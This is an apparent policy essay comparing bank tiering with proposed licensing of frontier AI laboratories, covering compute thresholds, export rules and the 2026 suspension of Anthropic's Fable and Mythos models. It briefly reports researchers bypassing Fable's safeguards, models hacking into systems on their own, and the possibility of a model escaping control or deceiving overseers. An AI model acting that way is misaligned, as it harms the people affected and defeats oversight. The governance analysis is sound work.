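The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of national regulators, ranks banks mostly by formula. It measures each bank with 13 indicators in five categories: size, connections to other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, complexity and cross-border business. For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a large sample of banks and multiplies by 10,000. The five categories count equally toward the bank's score. A bank with 3% of the sample total on every indicator would score 300, which falls in tier 2 (230 to 329 points). If its risk-weighted assets were $1 trillion,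 it would need an extra $15 billion of capital.

Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB publishes 2025 G-SIB list* (2025) explains that national authorities impose the capital requirements, following international standards. The FSB itself cannot collect that capital or close a bank that lacks it. National authorities can go beyond those standards, as the US Federal Reserve did in 2015 when it added a second formula that accounts for a bank's reliance on short-term borrowing and required American banks to meet the higher of the two results. The Basel Committee reviews whether members' rules match the common standard and publishes the results, which is something like certification, but without automatic trade bans.

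Governments cooperate because a bank's failure can spread, and because a large bank needs permission to operate in other countries. A regulator in London or Singapore can restrict a foreign bank that is poorly supervised at home. China accepts the ranking for five of its state-owned banks, which suggests that state ownership need not keep a company off an international list. But China might be less willing to disclose a laboratory's training methods than a bank's balance sheet.

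An AI treaty could borrow the idea of rising duties, for example by requiring stronger security and more frequent inspections at a company near the frontier than at one two years behind it. Nobody would have to decide which companies were good. Governments could start listing companies before agreeing on a treaty, as they did with banks.

The comparison between banks and AI laboratories has limits, though. A bank's tier measures how much damage its failure would do, and is a poor guide to how well it is run. Credit Suisse was on the list and still met its capital requirements shortly before the Swiss authorities arranged its emergency sale to UBS in 2023. Ranking AI companies by computing power would have the same weakness. The formula also scores companies relative to one another, so if every AI developer doubled its training computation, their scores would stay the same even though the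 danger might have grown. AI regulators would therefore need some absolute thresholds as well.

Regulators can also adjust capital requirements in small steps, and the extra capital absorbs losses from a bank's mistakes. There is no equivalent protection against a model that escapes its developer's control. The regulator would need the power to refuse permission for some training runs, which the FSB's list does not provide.

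### Country tiers and trusted companies in the AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, the United States tried ranking both states and companies. The Commerce Department announced controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The official text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country and the buyer.

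The rule divided countries into three tiers. The top tier contained the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and could get almost nothing. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Switzerland and several members of the European Union, such as Poland and Portugal.

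Companies could avoid part of their country's limit by earning trusted status, which required them to meet security standards. A company with universal status could build data centres in many countries under one authorisation, while one with national status needed approval for each country. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the main limits. The rule measured them in processing power, and the table converts them into advanced chips.

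| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 chips, with no licence and no effect on the country's cap |
| Ordinary buyers in a middle-tier country | About 50,000 chips for the whole country from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the United States |
| Company with national status | About 320,000 chips in one country by the end of 2027 |
| Company with universal status | 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and 25% outside the top tier altogether |

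American companies with universal status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company with one million advanced chips would have to keep at least 500,000 there and could place up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them.

Trusted status could matter more than the country's tier. A single company with national status could import over six times as many chips into a middle-tier country as all the ordinary buyers there combined. But the location of a company's headquarters limited the status it could earn. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) notes that universal status was open only to companies headquartered in top-tier countries. A Polish cloud company with the same locks, staff checks and cybersecurity as a French one could apply only for national status, because Poland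 was in the middle tier. A company headquartered in China could get neither. The test also applied to the parent company's headquarters, so a Chinese firm could not qualify by opening a French subsidiary.

This shows how company licences can preserve a ranking of states. Companies were rewarded for meeting the security conditions, but only those with headquarters in favoured countries could get the best reward. The headquarters condition had a reason, because a government can put pressure on a company based in its territory, and American officials trusted some governments more than others. But a treaty that promised to judge companies by their own record could not keep such a condition without ranking states.

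The rule's use of hardware would carry over better. A regulator can attach security conditions to a shipment of chips and refuse the next shipment if the buyer breaks them. The United States could do this alone, but a treaty would also need the countries that make the chips and the manufacturing equipment.

### From published tiers to individual deals

Exporters never had to comply with most of the rule, whose main requirements were due to apply in mid-May 2025, 120 days after publication. Two days before that date, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with the dozens of countries it had placed in a second tier. The complaint about relations is an example of the haves-and-have-nots problem, raised by the same government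 that had written the list.

The policies that followed dealt with buyers and countries individually. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the department to create a programme in which groups of American companies would offer foreign customers complete packages of chips, models and software with government support. In November the department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Both countries had been in the middle tier. In January 2026 the department began to consider, case by case, sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, after years of refusing almost all of them. Sellers had to have the chips tested independently in the United States and keep the volume below a limit tied to American sales.

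By June 2026, when the department used its export powers on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, it was making individual decisions about models as well as chips. Neither kind depended on a public ranking of all countries.

Individual deals spare governments the embarrassment of appearing in a second tier and let officials set conditions for a particular buyer. G42 and Humain did better under them than an ordinary buyer in a middle-tier country might have expected. But both companies had the support of wealthy governments that were negotiating large investments with Washington. A company in a poorer country cannot tell from the G42 approval what it would have to do to get the same treatment. The Diffusion rule was unequal, but its requirements were public, so a company could see which ones it failed.

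## What a laboratory would have to show to qualify

A treaty that judged companies by their own record would need requirements at least as clear as the Diffusion rule's. Negotiators would have to settle which work needs a licence, what an applicant must prove, and who decides whether the proof is good enough.

### Three licences and later additions

Trager and colleagues proposed three national licences in 2023, each with its own conditions. The numbers in the table are examples, and regulators would adjust the model threshold as training becomes more efficient.

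| Licence | Who would need one | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Describe the training method, data and hardware to the regulator in advance; evaluate the risks; guard against copying and harmful changes |
| Company | A firm that trains models above a set amount of computation | Demonstrate good security; follow guidance on sharing models; document past compliance |
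| Data centre | An operator with more than 1,000 advanced chips | Refuse unlicensed AI firms and projects; account for every chip bought; protect models from theft; report frontier training |

The company licence requires documented past compliance, which a new laboratory does not have. A regulator could issue a provisional licence and inspect more often. Company licences are unusual. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals and found four that require an authority's approval before training, but only two that license developers or users.

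Later proposals and laws ask developers for more. The most demanding addition is a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. Some claims in a safety case can be tested. For example, if a laboratory argues that its model will not help a novice make a pathogen, evaluators can try to get the model to help. An argument that the model would never deceive its overseers rests much more on judgement. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that people have little certainty about how to measure dangerous properties or which results should cause alarm.

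Protection of model weights is easier to inspect. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, so a thief could carry them out on a portable drive, and that a state might be unable to prove to others that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Security therefore has to be in place before training. Inspectors can check locks and access records, and can hire hackers to attack the laboratory. But if those hackers fail, that is only weak evidence that a foreign intelligence service would fail too. Trager and colleagues assume that determined states can steal AI systems, so a licence that required protection against such states might have no qualified applicants.

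Incident reporting has deadlines that anyone can check. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, a company has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Unreported incidents are harder to find, which is one reason the law also protects whistleblowers. California publishes only anonymous yearly summaries, but a licensing body would need the reports themselves because it has to judge individual companies.

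*Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September 2026 that licences for frontier AI should come with compulsory liability insurance. An official can check an insurance certificate in minutes, but choosing the amount of cover is much harder. Insurers have no record of losses from catastrophic AI accidents on which to base a premium, and might exclude such accidents from the policy.

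An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators dropped the requirement in response to opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill.

### Who would judge

The EU's AI Office is the nearest existing equivalent to a public judge of frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). These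 duties overlap heavily with the proposed licence conditions, but a developer does not need the AI Office's permission before training a model.

Regulators depend on developers to report even the amount of computation they use, which seems the most objective test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to verify those figures. Regulators could ask a developer to rerun part of a declared training run and compare the results, but this is not yet routine.

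A treaty could let private auditors do some of the checking. Trager and colleagues note that more than forty organisations certify forestry businesses against the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, while a separate body checks the certifiers. AI auditors could similarly confirm a laboratory's chip records, access controls and insurance. A laboratory that chose its own auditor might pick a lenient one, so the licensing body should assign the auditors. It should also judge the safety case itself, because experts are most likely to disagree about that part and a mistake there would do the most harm.

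### From chips to FLOP

The computation used in a training run equals the number of chips multiplied by the operations each chip can perform per second, the share of that capacity the run uses, and its length in seconds. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the format commonly used for training, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for the share used. A thousand such chips therefore perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table applies the same assumptions to larger clusters.

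| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

In 90 days, 100,000 chips would reach about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues expect sixteen H100s to reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, but on these assumptions those chips would need 18 days. To finish in a week, they would have to run at almost full capacity or at lower numerical precision.

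The thresholds for models and data centres in Trager and colleagues' scheme are fairly consistent, since the smallest data centre that would need a licence could train the smallest licensed model in a month. But a centre with 500 chips would need no licence and could train that model in 58 days. A limit on the number of chips also becomes looser as chips get faster, so Trager and colleagues suggest that a limit in FLOP per second may work better.

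The share of capacity used is the easiest number to misreport. If a laboratory ran 100,000 chips for 90 days at 40% of their capacity but claimed to have used only 10%, it would report 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below a threshold of 10²⁶, when the true total was four times higher. An inspector who could only count chips and days would not detect the lie, but measurements of electricity use and network traffic would help.

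### How many companies each threshold would cover

By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, had identified 33 models, from 12 developers, that were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Seven of the developers were American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) and three were Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI). The others were France's Mistral AI and Saudi Arabia's Aramco. Aramco, Huawei and Inflection were on the list only because of models at 1.0 or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a small change in how regulators counted computation could have removed them. Another 22 models might have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

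Far fewer companies had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI was confident only that xAI's Grok-3 had passed it, and speculatively estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had too. *SB 53 FAQs* instead lists xAI and OpenAI as the only developers publicly known to have passed it. If specialists cannot agree which companies are over a threshold, a regulator would need the companies' own records.

The number of companies that have trained models above 10²⁴ FLOP is harder to establish. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 such models. If each developer had trained an average of 2.75, as on Epoch AI's list, these models would have come from roughly 18 to 36 developers. The developers included Alibaba and DeepSeek, which were missing from the list for the higher threshold. A training run of this size takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour, which many universities and small companies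 could pay.

| Threshold | Models, mid-2025 | Companies needing a licence, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 to 100 | About 18 to 36 (rough estimate) |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | At least 33 | At least 12 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | A few at most | 1 to 3 |

These numbers have certainly grown. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (plausibly 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. At 2.75 models per company, 30 models would come from about 11 companies. A threshold of 10²⁶ would then cover nearly as many companies at the end of 2026 as 10²⁵ did in mid-2025.

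The projection could be too high, because developers have also found ways to improve models without larger training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that OpenAI broke with its earlier pattern of growth, under which GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP.

### The falling-cost objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that falling costs would make any fixed threshold ineffective. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they noted that training an image-recognition system of a given quality became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, with the cost halving about every 15 months. They concluded that licensing could delay the spread of dangerous models by a few years at most. After that, too many people would be able to afford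 one for governments to police them all.

Their other example supports them even more strongly. Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, took 384 Nvidia A100 chips and 60 days to train. Those chips are about a third as fast as H100s, so at 40% use the training took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Falcon would not have needed a model licence under the threshold that Trager and colleagues suggested that year.

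More recent estimates mostly show faster progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites studies in which the computation needed for a given result halved every 9 months for image recognition and every 8.4 months for language models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computation needed falls ten-fold each year, with an 80% range from two-fold to fifty-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least computation, which is close to what a regulator needs to know. The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for the computation a model needs to fall from 10²⁶ FLOP today to 10²⁴.

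| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Halving time | Time to fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold | 15 months | 8.5 years |
| Image recognition, later study | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 5 years |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 4.7 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2 years |
| MIRI's estimate | 60-fold | 2 months | 1.1 years |

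These rates are all uncertain. The studies that Epoch AI reviewed have error ranges from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, partly because developers rarely publish how much computation they used. The gains may also be smaller for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade for the largest training runs, but perhaps only 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. This somewhat reduces the concern about hobbyists, but does little to reduce it for a company just below 10²⁴ FLOP, whose runs are a hundred million times larger.

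Two further developments strengthen the objection. The first is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, the smaller model kept 97% of the original's capability and took 3% of the computation to train. An unlicensed company could therefore distill a licensed company's model. The second is that models such as o1 use extra computation when they run, which *Beyond Training* suggests might cut the training needed for a capability from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴.

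### Lower thresholds, capability tests and company size

How the threshold should change depends on what the licence is for. It should rise as training runs grow if the licence is meant to cover only the leading developers. But if the aim is to control a particular danger, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, as Barnett recommends. A treaty could not serve both purposes with a single threshold, because it would have to rise and fall at the same time.

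Lowering the threshold makes violations harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster just under that size could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month and 10²⁴ in three days. Tracking new chips from the factory should still work at lower thresholds, because so few factories make them. Chips already sold are harder to track, and Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the roughly 20 million advanced chips worldwide to a particular company.

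Regulators would also have to update the threshold quickly. California reviews its definitions once a year, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a threshold set at one review would be ten times too high by the next. The gap could widen further if AI speeds up AI research. In Tadepalli's simulations, progress accelerated without extra computing power or researchers in 49% of cases.

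A capability test measures what a model can do instead of guessing it from computation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition keeps up with the frontier automatically, but a company that stopped improving its model could fall outside it, even if the model was as dangerous as before. A fixed test for specific abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, would keep such a company covered. The European Commission can already consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk. The drawback of capability tests is that nobody can fully test a model before training it.

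Company size is easier to measure and does not depend on how efficient training has become. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example threshold of $1 billion a year in research spending would rarely need changing and would spare small companies the cost of compliance. California's SB 53 combines size with computation. It puts some duties on any developer above 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves others for those whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a concern that companies will stay just below either threshold. Revenue is also a poor measure for a laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing, so a treaty should count spending instead.

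A spending test is the best of these for deciding which companies need a licence, and regulators can still use computation to identify the training runs that need approval in advance. If a small laboratory reached a dangerous capability with too little spending and computation to meet either threshold, regulators could discover it only by testing the finished model, when it would be too late to refuse permission to train it.

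## Would company licences reduce inequality between states?

With a clear, public standard, a laboratory in any country would know what it had to do to qualify for frontier work. This is the main reason to think that licensing companies would be fairer to states than ranking them. The argument is sound, but it addresses only some of the complaints of governments without laboratories.

### Five complaints

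The haves-and-have-nots problem combines at least five complaints:

- Legal status: the treaty gives some states fewer rights than others.
- Ability to build: a state's companies lack the chips, money or staff for frontier work, whatever the law allows.
- Access to the products: people in a state cannot use the best models, or could lose them without warning.
- Share of the profits: the income and taxes from frontier AI go to other countries.
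- A vote on the rules: other governments decide what counts as safe.

A treaty could settle one of these complaints without settling the others. The NPT gives non-nuclear states a lower legal status but recognises their right to nuclear power. An AI treaty could instead give every state the same rights but leave most of them with no laboratory, no income from AI and no guaranteed access to it.

### The argument from equal status

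The argument for company licences has three steps:

1. The complaint is about a status that a treaty fixes by nationality.
2. A company licence is open to any company that qualifies, whatever its nationality.
3. Therefore no state is legally inferior to another.

The first premise is true only of the complaint about legal status. When an American order took two of the best AI models offline in June 2026, European politicians worried mainly about access. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called AI critical infrastructure and warned that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, objected to building on technology that a foreign government can switch off overnight. A licence open to French and Finnish companies would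 not have addressed either concern.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how the licensing is designed. International licensing could satisfy it if the standard were public and applied equally to companies wherever they were headquartered. National licensing cannot fully satisfy it as long as some countries have no regulator.

Secret tests can also exclude small foreign laboratories from a licensing system that is formally open to them, because they cannot prepare for a test they have never seen. The White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, only the big companies have read it, and the preview largely left out open-source developers.

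If both premises hold, company licences would reduce inequality between states in the right to apply for a licence. The treaty could still rank states in other ways, for example by giving two governments a veto over training runs, as MIRI's draft does.

Equal legal status is worth having even for a country with no AI laboratory today. Mistral, France's leading AI developer, was founded in 2023. A treaty that reserved frontier work for the countries whose companies led the field in 2022 would have shut France out before Mistral existed. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that Mistral and China's DeepSeek came fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders. Under company licences, latecomers like these would at least have the right to apply.

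Licensing companies would therefore resolve the complaint about legal status, provided that the treaty does not rank states elsewhere. It would remove the legal barrier to building frontier AI, but not the shortage of chips and money. It would not address access or profits, and whether a state gets a vote would depend on who sits on the licensing body's council.

### Where the licences would go

The main objection is that equal rules would still leave nearly all the licences in the United States and China, whose governments would control the companies that held them. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% in late 2025, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. They count the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six G7 countries combined. These counts are a year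 old and miss most of the world's chips, so the ratios are more useful than the totals.

Even so, the six countries could reach a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 37 days if they combined all 79,000 chips and used 40% of their capacity. The American chips would take less than three days. The six countries could meet the threshold once, but an American company could repeat the run every week and learn from each attempt.

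The cost is also rising quickly. Abecassis and colleagues cite projections that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the leading chip cluster will rise from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion.

Supporters of company licences can rightly reply that a treaty would not have caused this concentration, which came first. However, a treaty would make it illegal to catch up by spending less on security. That restriction is one of the treaty's purposes, but the burden would fall mostly on latecomers.

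The objection that governments control licence holders is harder to answer. An American laboratory has to obey the American government, whatever the terms of its international licence, and in June 2026 the government used that control to cut off every other country.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, through Project Glasswing. The model is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, which helps both defenders and attackers.

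Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble after Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary. Late on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

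The letter was an "is informed" notice, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Access returned in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, which stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again but kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic was still working with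 the government to restore Mythos to its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, which lasted from 26 June until the government cleared a wider release in early July, was a milder version of the same process. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes around 20 government-approved partners, whereas OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to making such a process permanent, partly because it keeps the best tools from "global partners".

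### The government's reasons

Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. If the safeguards on Fable could fail, a foreign intelligence service might get much of what Anthropic meant to reserve for trusted defenders. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

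*Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, adds a broader reason, which is that officials fear Chinese developers will use distillation to copy American models through ordinary paid access. On this view, the government is responsible for where a frontier model goes, as it is for an advanced chip. The fear has some basis, because Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way.

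Christakis concludes in *The Anthropic episode* that the order probably treated foreigners differently because of the legal tool the government used, not because it wanted to cut off Europe. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, Americans included, but no American law gave it a clear and immediate power to order that. Export controls gave it a quick power, but only over foreigners. The United States similarly restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s while Americans remained free to use it at home.

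This account of the motive is persuasive, but it gives foreign users little reassurance. A government whose fastest power works only against foreigners will tend to treat them worse whenever it is in a hurry. Christakis also stresses that the shutdown affected Americans as much as anyone else, which was true for the first two weeks. From 26 June, a group of American organisations had Mythos back while Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting.

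If Congress gave a regulator the power to suspend a dangerous model for all users, officials would not need to use nationality as a substitute for risk. Rasser proposes a security review agency with emergency powers of this kind, and proposes that allies eventually recognise one another's reviews.

### The critics' case

Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed only minor vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting it. Some of the officials involved reportedly came to regard the document that had caused the alarm as misleading. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted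 Congress to create a transparent process for doing so.

The legal basis was also weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his letter covered every foreigner. Foreign users also receive only the model's answers, not the model itself, so it is uncertain whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on these grounds on 23 June.

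Other critics suspected the government's motives. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Rasser says some would call the June order retaliation, though his case for a new agency does not depend on that. Even the possibility of retaliation is troubling for a foreign government, because its hospitals could lose access to a model over an unrelated dispute in Washington.

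The most important criticism for a treaty is that the order sorted people by nationality. It blocked a French or British engineer defending a power grid, but not an American criminal. Christakis made this criticism too, though he rejected the idea that Europe was the target. A treaty that licensed companies on safety grounds would repeat the mistake unless it sorted them by risk.

### What foreign users lost

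Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost Fable. The immediate damage was probably modest, because Fable had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have depended on it yet, and Anthropic's older models still worked. Losing Mythos was more serious for the organisations that had it, because they were using it to find security flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Axios reports that the loss of Mythos set back allied countries' cyber capabilities.

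The larger loss was confidence that access would last. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from an official advisory body, called the episode the first real use of a "kill switch" on frontier AI. It warned that AI could change from a cheap commodity into a scarce resource controlled by a few actors. It added that running American models in French data centres would not solve the problem, because the United States could still order the companies to switch the models off.

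Foreign users already depended on others' decisions before June. When Anthropic announced an earlier version of Mythos in April, it chose around 40 technology firms and other institutions to receive it. UN Today objected that a private company had made this choice without international oversight. By July the US government was making such choices, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official denied that the government approved releases.

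The new system is hard for foreign governments to plan around. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty outside the administration about the "trusted partner" programme, which gives selected companies early access to new models. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unresolved whether the unpublished framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Participation is officially voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate.

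An international licence for Anthropic would have changed none of this. A licence to build a model does not require the company to sell it abroad, and it does not stop the home state from blocking the sale.

### Too dangerous for outsiders but not for insiders

A government without a laboratory might also object that the treaty is inconsistent, because it treats frontier work as too dangerous for that country's companies but allows American and Chinese companies to do it. An uncontrollable AI system built in California would threaten Kenya as much as one built in Nairobi. The French council suspects a commercial motive, and says that large technology companies use unproven claims of danger to keep the most advanced technology, and the revenue from it, in a few hands.

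The best reply is that the danger depends partly on who does the work. Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, but Anthropic thought only the version with strong safeguards was safe to offer the public. Two laboratories could train identical models and create very different risks if one let thieves copy the weights.

This reply works for dangers that skill and security can reduce, such as theft and misuse. But if Scher and colleagues are right that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, the reply fails for superintelligence, and the consistent policy is to ban everyone from working on it. The same objection applies to an international laboratory with an exclusive right to build it.

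The US government could not give that reply in June, because its order applied to an Anthropic engineer with a French passport but not to an American colleague with the same skills and security checks.

A treaty could make the reply more convincing by applying the published standard to the current leaders, with a real chance that some would fail. The Center for American Progress refers to many recent incidents in which models hacked into systems on their own. If a licensing body approved the laboratories behind those models and then refused a careful newcomer, states without laboratories would have good reason to call the standard an excuse.

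### One state with no laboratory

The two designs and the possible remedies are easier to judge from one country's position. Marland, an imagined state, has ten million people, an economy of $300 billion a year, good universities and no AI laboratory.

If the treaty ranks states, Marland is in the lower class, so a group of its engineers who want to train a frontier model must emigrate or give up, however careful they are.

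Under international licensing, the same engineers can apply for a licence at home, which greatly improves Marland's legal position. Its practical position hardly changes, because the leading training run of 2028 costs $6.6 billion, or 2.2% of Marland's annual GDP, and the chips to run it cost $20.6 billion, or almost 7%. The engineers could rent American chips instead, but the United States could cut off their access.

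Its hospitals are no better off either. If they use an American model and the United States repeats the June order, they lose the model under both designs.

### Reserved licences and joint laboratories

One remedy is to reserve some licences for companies from states like Marland. This helps only if the treaty limits the total number, because otherwise any qualified company could get a licence without a reservation. With a limit, a reservation keeps a place open for latecomers, but a foreign company could take it through a local subsidiary, as has happened with reserved seabed sites. A lower safety standard for reserved licences would make them easier to get, but it would also invalidate the reply to the consistency objection. Marland lacks money and chips, so reserved computing power would be more useful to it than a reserved licence.

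A jointly owned laboratory would address the shortage directly. Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with some AI capability, build frontier models together. Training a model is expensive, and the cost is the same however many people use it, so countries can save by paying it once. The partners would also have people to recruit, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

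Under company-level tiering, this laboratory would apply for a licence like any other. It would not need the monopoly that Hausenloy and colleagues want for MAGIC.

The plan is plausible but expensive. The European Union intends to build five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and one of them could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Abecassis and colleagues value the EU's commitments at more than €20 billion, roughly the projected price of a single leading cluster in 2028. Announced spending on OpenAI's Stargate project alone exceeds $100 billion a year. The partners would also need advanced chips, most of which American companies design, so they would depend on American hardware instead of American models. That would be an improvement, because the United States can block future chip shipments but cannot easily switch off chips already installed.

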